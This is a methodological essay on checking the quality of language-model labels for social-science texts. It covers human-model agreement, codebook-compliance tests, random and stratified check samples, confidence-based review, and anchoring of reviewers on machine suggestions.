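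In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) avoided relying on human labels by choosing a task whose correct answers were on record. GPT-4, crowd workers and three researchers with doctorates read 500 tweets by American politicians and guessed each politician's party.

| Who guessed | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% |
| Experts, on average | 83% |
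| Experts, majority vote | 86% |
| Crowd workers, on average | 80% |
| Crowd workers, most common answer of ten | 85% |

Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers thought a Democrat had written a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 correctly labeled the writer a Republican, with the explanation that such messages can be connected with opposition to abortion.

Törnberg's experiment shows that a model can beat experts at inferring a fact about an author. But most labels in social science, such as whether a tweet is an attack, have no official record to check against, so somebody has to decide the right answer. Törnberg says that careful validation remains essential.

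### A comparison without an answer key

Nakamura and colleagues asked whether models agree with people as closely as people agree with one another, and treated nobody's labels as the truth. They chose one yes-or-no category, such as moral rhetoric in party manifestos, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each category. Three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled every text without conferring. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. Each of 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts for one category.

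Agreement among the three humans varied widely. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the tasks into two groups of seven, one above an alpha of 0.4 and one below.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and humans, all models except Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
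| Share of texts on which models matched one human when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| The same share when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

All the models except Mistral-7B, the oldest and weakest, agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. On the less reliable tasks, the models' agreement with the humans was slightly higher, which can happen if people make different mistakes but the model's labels match the interpretation they share. The models also disagreed with people mainly on texts that people disagreed about. Disagreement among models can therefore help select texts for review, as a later section explains. Agreement between crowd workers and the three researchers was consistently lower.

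Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders to models on quality alone, and that a disagreement between model and human should not automatically count as the model's error. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is too strong for the study's design, because the human coders had no training, practice or joint calibration. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often, and that they did not compare the models with trained expert coders.

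The instructions also lacked detail. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, drafted most of the codebook content from the published articles, with definitions limited to ten words. The researchers then checked and corrected the drafts. Human agreement reached an alpha of 0.67 on only three of the 14 tasks, and matching human agreement means little when that agreement is poor. On emotive rhetoric, labels assigned by coin flip would have agreed with the humans' labels about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

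Nakamura and colleagues also tested three other tasks using detailed codebooks from earlier research, including one with three categories and one with twelve. The best models again agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For example, two of them reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders of British manifestos, who averaged 0.45 among themselves. So the result doesn't depend entirely on yes-or-no categories or short instructions, although 0.45 is a low standard to match.

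### Why equal agreement is not enough

Coders can agree with one another and still fail to measure the construct, as ChatGPT and the human raters did with the speed-dating transcripts. One of the 14 studies argues that people in richer countries expect climate policy to cost them more. The codebook for this task covers taxes, fees and prices, and labels other kinds of harm "no". If a respondent fears losing a job at an oil refinery, every careful coder, human or machine, would answer "no", although losing a job is a material cost. The humans' alpha on this task was 0.75, one of the highest in the study.

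The same agreement rate can also hide different kinds of error. Suppose two people each mislabel 10% of texts at random in a yes-or-no task. They will agree on 82% of the texts (81% that both label correctly and 1% that both label wrongly). If a model that also mislabels 10%, but always the same kind of text, such as sarcastic attacks by one party's candidates, replaces one of them, it will still agree with the remaining person on 82%. The person's random errors would only shrink a measured difference between the parties, whereas the model's errors could reverse it.

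Models and people tend to struggle with the same texts, which makes such a hidden pattern less likely, but there are exceptions. Haman cites a 2026 study by Goodall and colleagues in which models labelled ethnographic texts far too inaccurately to be reliable, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly. Pita describes a similar gap for appeals to moral authority, where the best human coder reached an F1 of 0.67 against the other coders and the best model reached 0.25.

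### Testing whether a model follows the codebook

A model may also label texts by its general idea of a category and ignore the researcher's definition. Halterman and Keith devised several tests for this, which they ran on the Pakistan codebook:

- They added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present.
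- They replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as LABEL_1.
- They swapped the names, so that "riot", for example, might stand above the definition of terrorism.

Two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, largely failed the elephant test because they did not apply the rule consistently. They also did worse when the category names were uninformative or swapped, so they were relying partly on the names. In other tests, Mistral-7B labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It chose "rally" for an event that fitted the definition of a demonstration, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the text.

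Training on human labels helped considerably. Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan texts rose from 0.53 to 0.82, but this took about 21,000 labelled examples.

These are small models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do much better on some of the same material. When Nakamura and colleagues applied the Pakistan codebook to 100 texts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three doctoral students averaged 0.46. The newer models may have been trained on the data, since Halterman and Keith had released it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that any human reader will apply a codebook better than a model. Progress is uneven. On types of protest, the top model in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* matched only 61% of the reference labels.

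The tests are still worth running on a new codebook, and the simplest need no reference labels. A researcher can give the model a definition from the codebook and ask which category it belongs to, or reorder the categories and count how many labels change.

Halterman and Keith also found mistakes in the reference labels. They reviewed samples of 24 to 62 texts from each of their three datasets and judged the human label wrong in 4% to 10% of cases. Researchers should correct such mistakes, but they should recheck a random sample of the texts on which the model and the coders agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed. If they recheck only the disagreements, every correction in the model's favour raises its score, while mistakes that the model shares with the coders go unnoticed.

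### Could a better model supply the standard?

*AI and Research Methods* describes human-coded standards as "less secure" now that models match or exceed people on some tasks. One response is to use the strongest models to make the reference labels.

Haman's ContentBench contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, in five categories that include praise, criticism and sarcasm. A post entered the set only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and Haman then checked the labels. The best of the low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of these labels, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched only 4% on the hardest sarcastic posts.

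The high scores show that cheap models can reproduce the labels of expensive ones on clear cases. We can't infer from them how well either would do on a real collection, because the selection removed every post on which the three judges disagreed. Two of those judges had also written the posts. Haman acknowledges that the results apply only to clearly classifiable texts, and presents the set as one of several, with human-coded sets to follow where appropriate.

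Bisbee and Spirling's 2026 working paper is titled *What to Do When Humans Are No Longer the Gold Standard*. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a 2025 presentation on the same problem, they call a "gold standard" sample necessary but say researchers can make it by hand or with one of the newest models. They also argue that labelling errors rarely overturn a study's conclusions. Their simulations support this mainly where errors are unrelated to the other variables, and they warn that errors related to those variables (differential error) complicate matters.

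Using a stronger model as the standard is a sensible way to find out what a researcher loses by choosing a cheaper one. But the comparison won't reveal errors that both models share. It also can't show whether the researcher's definition was clear, because no person has had to apply it.

Human reference labels remain the better default, even where models read more accurately than the available coders, because the people who make them can question the definition and are less likely to share the model's particular mistakes. A single label from one hurried coder offers little of either benefit. If a model's labels keep looking more defensible than the coders' when both are checked against the codebook, the researcher should find or train better coders before reporting the model's error rate.

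### Texts with two defensible labels

Some disagreements remain even with a good codebook. In one United Nations speech, a representative of the Maldives described climate change as "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". The task was to decide whether the speech treated climate change as a security threat. The original codebook listed threats to a country's existence as a borderline case without saying how to label them. The revised version counts them if the speaker also conveys urgency or calls for emergency action. The representative said that climate change "is happening now", but coders could still disagree about whether that is urgent enough.

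When coders meet such a text, they should try to write a rule that settles it and apply that rule to every similar text. If no reasonable rule settles it, they should record both labels and the argument for each. Nakamura and colleagues warn against placing all unclear texts in one category by default, which can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They recommend marking a text as ambiguous whenever the coders can't rule out a second reasonable label.

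Dropping these texts is also risky. It makes the model look more accurate than it will be on the full collection, and it changes the comparison between groups if one group's texts are harder to classify. It is better to report the model's score twice, once with either label accepted for the ambiguous texts and once without those texts, and to state their number. The researcher can then use the bounds described in a later section to test whether moving the ambiguous texts from one category to the other changes the study's conclusion.

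If a large share of the sample is ambiguous, the construct itself needs rethinking. The three coders disagreed on nearly half of their paired labels for emotive rhetoric, defined as language that provokes an emotional response beyond its literal policy content. Readers respond differently to the same speech, so adding coders would not have fixed the definition. A researcher could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether the speaker names an emotion, or measure how a sample of readers responds.

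## Choosing which labels to check and how many

Once the codebook is ready and the coders are trained, the researcher has to choose which texts they will label. Most projects benefit from both a random check sample and targeted review, and the random sample should come first.

### Drawing the sample

A check sample can represent the unread texts only if the researcher selects it at random and knows each text's probability of selection. In the simplest design, a computer draws 400 texts at random from a list of 20,000, so every text has a 2% chance of being selected. If the researcher instead takes the first 400 texts, or 400 that look typical, they don't know these probabilities and can't calculate them later.

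The list from which texts are sampled for checking should contain the whole collection the researcher will analyse, including texts the model refused to label. A good score on a public benchmark or on last year's tweets shows only how well the model labels those texts.

Texts that appear in many records need special care. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, used three language models to find research grants among 799,675 records of donations to American universities. Many records shared the same wording, so there were only 121,070 distinct descriptions. The single word "Education" covered 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong label there would have mattered more than thousands of others. Koomullil always included descriptions like this in the check sample and drew the rest at random.

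The check sample also has to stay separate from the texts used to improve the prompt. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on the same 100 texts, and each has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 90% by luck. Fang and colleagues therefore keep the reference labels apart from prompt examples and tuning. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for lawyers written partly by employees of the software company Relativity. It cites a stricter rule, that the person who writes the prompt should not have labelled the check sample or seen what is in it.

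### How many texts to check

For a simple random sample of $n$ texts, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of $p$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the labels are 90% accurate, checking 100 texts gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and checking 400 gives about 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The size of the collection hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so checking 400 texts gives about the same margin for a collection of two million as for one of 20,000.

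Estimating recall takes a much larger sample when the category is rare, because only texts that belong to the category count towards the estimate. If 5% of texts are attacks on an opponent, a sample of 400 will contain about 20 attacks. If the machine finds 16 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so the machine could be missing anywhere from one attack in twelve to two in five.

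Ahmadia and colleagues correct a common mistake on this point. Lawyers often cite a sample of about 385 documents as enough for a margin of 5 points. For recall, that means 385 documents that belong to the category, so at a prevalence of 5% the whole sample would need about 7,700. (The figure of 385 covers the worst case, a recall of 50%. If recall is near 80%, about 250 will do, which still means checking some 5,000 documents.)

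A check on a comparison between groups needs enough texts from each group. In the earlier example of a reversed finding, the machine's bias differed between the two groups by about 12 percentage points. With 200 checked texts from each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points, so the check would almost certainly detect it. With 50 from each group, the margin is about 12 points, and the check would miss the difference roughly half the time.

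### Sampling some texts more heavily

A simple random sample can waste effort on texts that don't help resolve any open question. Suppose the machine marks 1,000 of 20,000 campaign statements as attacks. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of those, so the estimate of precision would be as uncertain as the estimate of recall. The researcher can instead use a *stratified sample*, which divides the collection into groups (strata) and draws separately from each, in this case 200 from the marked statements and 200 from the rest.

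The sample no longer resembles the collection, so each checked text needs a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. This weight is the number of texts in the collection that it represents.

| | Statements | Checked | Weight | Real attacks among those checked | Estimated attacks in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as attacks | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 160 | 800 |
| Not marked | 19,000 | 200 | 95 | 2 | 190 |

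Precision is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and its interval has narrowed from 58–92% to about 74–85%. Recall is 800 out of 990, or 81%. A researcher who forgot the weights would divide 160 by 162 and report a recall of 99%.

However, sampling more of the marked statements has not improved the estimate of recall. That estimate now depends on two missed attacks that each stand for 95 statements, and its interval is roughly 54% to 94%. Improving it requires checking more of the statements the machine rejected, starting where misses are likely. If a second model marks 1,000 of the 19,000 rejected statements as attacks, the researcher can draw 100 of those, and each will have a weight of 10. Most of the remaining sample should then go to the 18,000 statements that both models rejected, because even a tiny error rate there can add up to many missed attacks.

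Koomullil used this kind of design, with six strata based on the three models' votes. Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying by any subgroups the researcher plans to compare, such as time periods or sources.

Very unequal selection probabilities can distort some estimates. To estimate a dollar total, Koomullil gave descriptions covering more money a higher chance of selection. Some descriptions of small grants had a chance below 1 in 5,000, so each one drawn stood for more than 5,000 descriptions. This had little effect on the estimated dollar total, because those grants were worth so little, but it distorted counts of descriptions. An early version of the paper reported that all three models differed from a human reader on 16.8% of descriptions, after weighting. Without two heavily weighted descriptions, the figure was 4.3%, and two other readers agreed with the models on both.

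Researchers should therefore choose selection probabilities to suit the statistic they intend to report, and set a minimum so that no text's probability is close to zero. The minimum also matters for the statistical corrections described in a later section. Baumann and colleagues note that one of these corrections works however biased the machine labels are, but only if the selection probabilities are known and not close to zero.

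### When the sample contains no errors

If coders check $n$ randomly chosen texts and find no errors, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about $3/n$. For 100 texts, that limit is about 3%. This *rule of three* comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$, the error rate at which a sample would contain no errors only 5% of the time. The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work here because it wrongly gives a margin of zero.

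A sample of 150 with no errors puts the error rate below 2%, and one of 300 puts it below 1%. The error-free sample of 24 in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* is consistent with an error rate as high as about 12%.

Even an error rate below 1% may be too high for a rare category. In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, the machine correctly found 400 members of a category and rejected 98,605 texts. If coders read 300 of the rejected texts and found no members, the rejected texts could still contain as many as 986, and recall could be as low as 29%.

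### Finding the doubtful labels

After checking the random sample, researchers can correct some of the errors through targeted review. They can identify doubtful labels from four signals: disagreement among models, variation across repeated runs of one model, the probabilities a model assigns to each label, and the confidence level it outputs when prompted.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the first of these with 13 models. If $p$ is the share of models that answer "yes" for a text, their measure of disagreement is

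$$2p(1-p)$$

Disagreement among the models is the chance that two models picked at random, with repeats allowed, give different labels. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. On the seven tasks where the human coders were more reliable, it averaged 0.250 for texts on which the coders disagreed and 0.075 for texts on which they were unanimous. The gap was similar on the tasks where the coders were less reliable, at 0.239 against 0.085.

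Disagreement among models helps identify texts that people also find hard. It is less clear how well disagreement identifies errors, because a text that divides people may have no single right label. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement between repeated runs of a single model also signals ambiguity, though how well depends on the model.

Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate course had collected by asking OpenAI models the same hard questions 50 times each. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in about three quarters of cases, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these were not labelling tasks, so the 48% doesn't carry over to current studies. In Pangakis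 and Wolken's labelling tasks, stable labels were more accurate than unstable ones.

### How many errors confidence catches

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls confidence-based review the dominant way of dividing labelling between models and people. The model labels everything, and people check the low-confidence labels. The method's success depends on how many of the model's errors are among the labels people check.

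A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) connects the reading effort to the errors left over. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, and people read a share $b$ of the texts and catch a share $c$ of the errors, then the error rate among the unread labels is

$$e\,\frac{1-c}{1-b}$$

Say 10% of labels are wrong and people read 20% of the texts. If they choose the texts at random, they catch 20% of the errors, and 10% of the unread labels are still wrong. If they choose the texts using a signal good enough for them to catch half the errors, 6.25% of the unread labels are wrong. To get that down to 2%, the texts they read would have to contain 84% of the errors.

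Recent tests suggest that confidence often falls well short of that. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, including stance, politeness and hate speech. None of the services returned usable probabilities, so the researchers prompted each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the median results across 15 tasks at a confidence threshold of 90.

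| Model | Share of texts at or above 90 | Accuracy on those texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85% | 63% |

With Fable 5.1, people would have to read about four fifths of the texts to leave the rest 95% accurate. With GPT-5.6 Sol they would read only a quarter, but about a quarter of the unread labels would be wrong. A threshold of 90 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a researcher who switches models has to choose it again. (Accuracy here means agreement with a single benchmark label per text, and some of those labels are debatable.)

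Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. On figurative language, labels with at least 90% confidence were 97.5% accurate. On empathy in online peer support, Jev assigned that level of confidence to its labels for 78% of the texts, and 62% of those labels were wrong. If people had checked only the other 22% of texts, nearly half of all the texts would have kept a wrong label, and the checkers would have caught less than a third of the errors even if every label they checked was wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that researchers need a small set of human labels for each construct before they trust any confidence threshold.

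*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested small open-weight models on financial questions and measured how many errors people would catch by reading a fixed share of the answers. Reading the 20% that looked most doubtful from the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong answers, while reading a random 20% would have caught about 20%. Using programs that examined the models' internal calculations to choose the answers raised this to between 26% and 40%, but requires access to the models' weights.

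Checking only low-confidence cases misses the errors a classifier makes with high confidence, and training a cheaper classifier on a language model's labels can make such errors a larger share of the total. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested classifiers for detecting hate speech on TikTok. The share of errors made with more than 90% confidence was 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels, 11% to 30% for those trained on a GPT model's labels, and 21% to 39% for those trained on a Qwen model's labels.

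### Why doubtful texts cannot replace the random sample

Using several models doesn't solve this problem, because they can make the same mistake. All three of Koomullil's language models differed from the human reference label on 25 of the 651 checked texts, or 3.8%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 0.2%. At least one model was wrong on 150 texts, and reading only the texts on which the models disagreed would have missed one in six of these. The number of texts that all three models got wrong was higher (42 to 70) when Koomullil used an individual reader's labels or the majority view of the three readers as the reference.

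In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Combining less similar models should help a little, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more of their errors.

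A researcher who reviews only doubtful labels cannot notice mistakes that all the models make with confidence. Only the random sample regularly includes texts on which all the models confidently agreed. The researcher also has to keep the random sample's results separate from those of the targeted review, unless they know the selection probabilities for both.

Researchers can combine the two by giving doubtful texts a higher but known chance of selection. Baumann and colleagues tested a version that picks texts by predicting where the model is likely to be wrong, with 10% of the selection spread evenly over all texts. Koomullil simulated a similar scheme using texts that people had already labelled. With 100 labels, the typical error in the dollar total was 42% smaller than when selection depended on dollar amounts alone. With other versions of the reference labels, the reduction was 9% to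 36%. The scheme did worse than selection by dollar amounts when the predictions of doubt were poorly calibrated, so a small project is probably better off with a plain random or stratified sample.

### Setting a pass mark

Before anyone looks at the results, the researcher should write down what result would make the labels good enough to use. Otherwise, it is tempting to accept whatever score comes back. Fang and colleagues advise basing the target on how the labels will be used. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise argue that the right level of recall for a document review depends on what is at stake, so reaching 75% or 80% does not by itself make the review complete.

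Researchers can work backwards from the planned finding to decide how much error is acceptable and how many labels to check. A researcher who expects a 10-point gap between two parties might decide that the machine's net error (overstatement minus understatement) may differ between them by no more than 5 points. If the machine treats both parties alike and about 10% of its labels are wrong, the researcher needs to check roughly 300 texts from each party to show that the difference is within this limit. A total of 100 texts would be too few, even if the machine labeled all of them correctly.

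The unfavourable end of the confidence interval should meet the requirement, not just the estimate. Suppose the requirement is 85% accuracy. If 90 of 100 checked labels are correct, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the check doesn't establish that the machine meets the requirement. If 360 of 400 are correct, the check does establish it, because the interval starts at about 87%. The plan should also name the groups and categories that must meet the requirement separately.

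Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to be wary of committing to exact numbers in advance, and to leave room to renegotiate if the documents turn out to be unusually difficult. That is reasonable when an opposing party has to agree to the change. A researcher working alone needs no one's agreement, and so should report both the original numbers and the reason for any change.

### After a failure

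When the labels fail the check, the coders should read the errors and look for a pattern. The model may be failing to apply an exclusion in the codebook or making more errors on one source or language, or the program that converts its answers into categories may be losing labels. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. The researcher can then revise the prompt or codebook, or try a different model.

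Reading those errors makes the failed sample part of the tuning data, so the next test needs a fresh random sample. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against assuming that a fix has worked, and recommend recording the failure, the remedy and the new result.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose the pass mark is 88 correct out of 100 and the machine's true accuracy stays at 85%. The machine has about a one in four chance of passing on a single sample, and about a three in four chance of passing at least once in five fresh samples. Larger samples reduce this risk, as does requiring the lower end of the interval to reach the mark. The researcher should set a limit on the number of attempts and report all of them.

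If the labels still fail, the researcher can merge two categories that the model confuses, drop the failing category, or have people label a smaller collection by hand. Labels with high recall but poor precision may still work as a filter if people read everything the machine selects. The researcher may also be able to keep the machine labels and correct the estimate statistically, if they drew the check sample at random and recorded the selection probabilities.

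## Keeping reviewers from following the machine

A check sample measures the machine's errors only if people label it independently. Many projects instead show a reviewer the machine's label and ask them to confirm or change it. If the reviewer changes 3% of the labels, that could mean either that the machine was right 97% of the time or that the reviewer approved most labels without much thought.

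Two related biases can lead reviewers to accept a wrong label. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output too much weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the output. *Anchoring* is staying close to the first answer seen, whatever its source, so it can affect even reviewers who don't particularly trust the model.

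### Labelling with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw GPT-4's labels, either listed below the text or already highlighted on the form.

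| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (listed suggestions) |

The suggestions saved no time. Workers who saw them took some seconds longer, possibly because they also had to rate them. These workers felt more confident than the others. They failed test questions about as often, so they had not simply stopped reading.

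The suggestions would have changed a finding. Without them, workers labeled 4 excerpts as describing a vaccine decision based on data, making this the rarest of the personal motivations. With them, workers applied the label to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second most common.

The task had no answer key, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was better or how many wrong suggestions the workers caught. Unaided workers may have overlooked labels that applied, and the suggestions may have reminded them. But the same shift appeared in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), where annotators labeled comments about housing, first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. Agreement among the annotators rose sharply and the mix of labels changed. The model's labels showed no similar shift between the two rounds, which suggests the comments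 did not cause the change.

If two coders start from the same suggestion, their Krippendorff's alpha partly measures how closely both followed it, so this higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality.

Experts working on more factual questions seem harder to sway. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the specialists who maintain the Global Terrorism Database. The specialists recorded nine facts, such as the country and the number of casualties, for 212 sets of news reports. With a model's suggestions, they worked 25% faster and adopted about 60% of them. They also agreed with the model more than 55% of the time when they couldn't see its answers, so the suggestions probably changed few of their decisions, though the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. They accepted 92% of suggestions for the country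 but only 40% for the more loosely defined location.

A small study of video labelling, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), also found less anchoring. Its 18 annotators worked 23% faster with AI suggestions and became more consistent, but the variety of labels they used hardly changed.

### How this inflates the machine's score

In the New York experiment, GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but its F1 rose because the workers' labels moved towards them. Llama 3.1's F1 rose by as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

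Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a share $e$ of machine labels is wrong, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those errors and leave the correct labels alone. The machine's measured accuracy is then

$$1 - e\,c$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the machine appears 90% accurate when it is 80% accurate. It would pass a test that required 85%, and a larger sample would not reveal the problem.

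Reviewers who follow the machine can also hide differential error. If a model labels too many of one party's statements as attacks and reviewers approve most of those labels, the check will show little difference in error rates between the parties, but the data will still be biased. Reference labels therefore have to come from people who have not seen the machine's answers.

### How many wrong suggestions people catch

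Statistical offices faced this problem long before language models, when one clerk checked another's coding. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers who could see the first coder's answer missed at least half of the errors.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people caught errors in suggestions presented as coming from AI. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and deliberately put errors in some of them.

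| Error in the suggestion | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the task's written rules | 31% |

The last kind of error is the closest to a codebook error, because the number looks right until the reviewer applies the definition. Every worker saw suggestions, with no comparison group working without them, so workers may have missed some errors more because the task was hard than because they deferred to the machine. Reviewers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

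People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small to matter. Some workers had to type the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

### Whether the model's reasons help

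Even if an explanation omits the real cause of a label, it might help a reviewer notice a mistake, though the evidence is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test and an AI's answers, 40% of which were wrong. People replaced a wrong answer with the right one 27.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 47.5% of the time when they also saw its explanation, so more than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected.

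In a separate experiment, explanations did not help people with visual puzzles. The 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after seeing the answer, and 49% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

A persuasive explanation can also make people less accurate than they would be without help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers whether factual claims were true. When GPT-3.5's explanation was correct, workers who read it were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% unaided. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% unaided. Showing workers arguments for both answers reduced this over-reliance, but their overall accuracy was no better than when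 they read relevant Wikipedia passages.

The results may be mixed because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, while many of the fact-checkers had only the model's explanation. Reviewers of labels have the text, so the safest explanation to show them is a short one they can check against it, such as a quoted passage and the codebook rule it is supposed to meet.

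Researchers can also use explanations without showing them to reviewers. In a study of classroom conversations, *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), the explanations for wrong labels were longer and contained more hedging. A program could use these signs to pick texts for reviewers to check.

### Crowd workers who ask a model

Hiding the machine label achieves little if the coder pastes the text into a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using language models. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey itself.)

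The researchers' most common clues that workers had used AI were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work. A category label has no writing style, so a labelling project offers even less evidence. Researchers commonly use warnings, attention checks and copy blocking as precautions, but determined workers can get around them.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots, but its crowd workers still agreed with the human coders less than the models did. If most of the workers had consulted a good model, their labels would probably have been closer to the models'. So the precautions may have kept most workers from using models without making the labels any better, which is another reason to use trained coders for reference labels.

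### A blind first pass, then an open second one

In blind review, coders label each text without seeing the machine label. Harris and French (1980) describe an early model, used for American death statistics, in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*. Clerks coded the causes of death in batches of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates. From the 1970 data onwards, two other clerks independently coded a tenth of each batch, and a computer compared the three sets of codes. If the first clerk's error rate was above 5%, another clerk recoded the whole batch. The old system had been less reliable because checkers saw the first clerk's codes and tended to favour them.

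The researcher also has to hide confidence scores, explanations and anything else that reveals the machine label. The order of the texts can reveal it too, so if half of a stratified sample consists of texts the machine marked as attacks, the researcher should shuffle those texts in with the rest.

Labelling texts blind takes longer than checking a model's labels. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts and then tried labelling blind. Their agreement with the model and with each other fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. Two people and 40 texts are too few to show that anchoring was harmless, but they give a rough estimate of the extra time. If assisted review takes two minutes per text, a blind check of 400 texts takes about 20 hours instead of 13. For 20,000 texts, blind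 review would add more than 330 hours, so it makes sense to review the check sample blind even if the rest of the collection gets assisted review.

Blind coders make mistakes too. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that error rates of 10% to 20% were not uncommon when people coded occupations and industries. Some coders gave different answers for more than 10% of cases when they recoded the same material.

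A second pass can catch some of these mistakes. After the blind labels are locked, a reviewer sees the machine label for each text where the two labels differ, and for a random sample of texts where they agree. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel a large image collection. On a difficult set of images, annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disagreements. Some of those changes were probably real corrections, and others may have come from anchoring.

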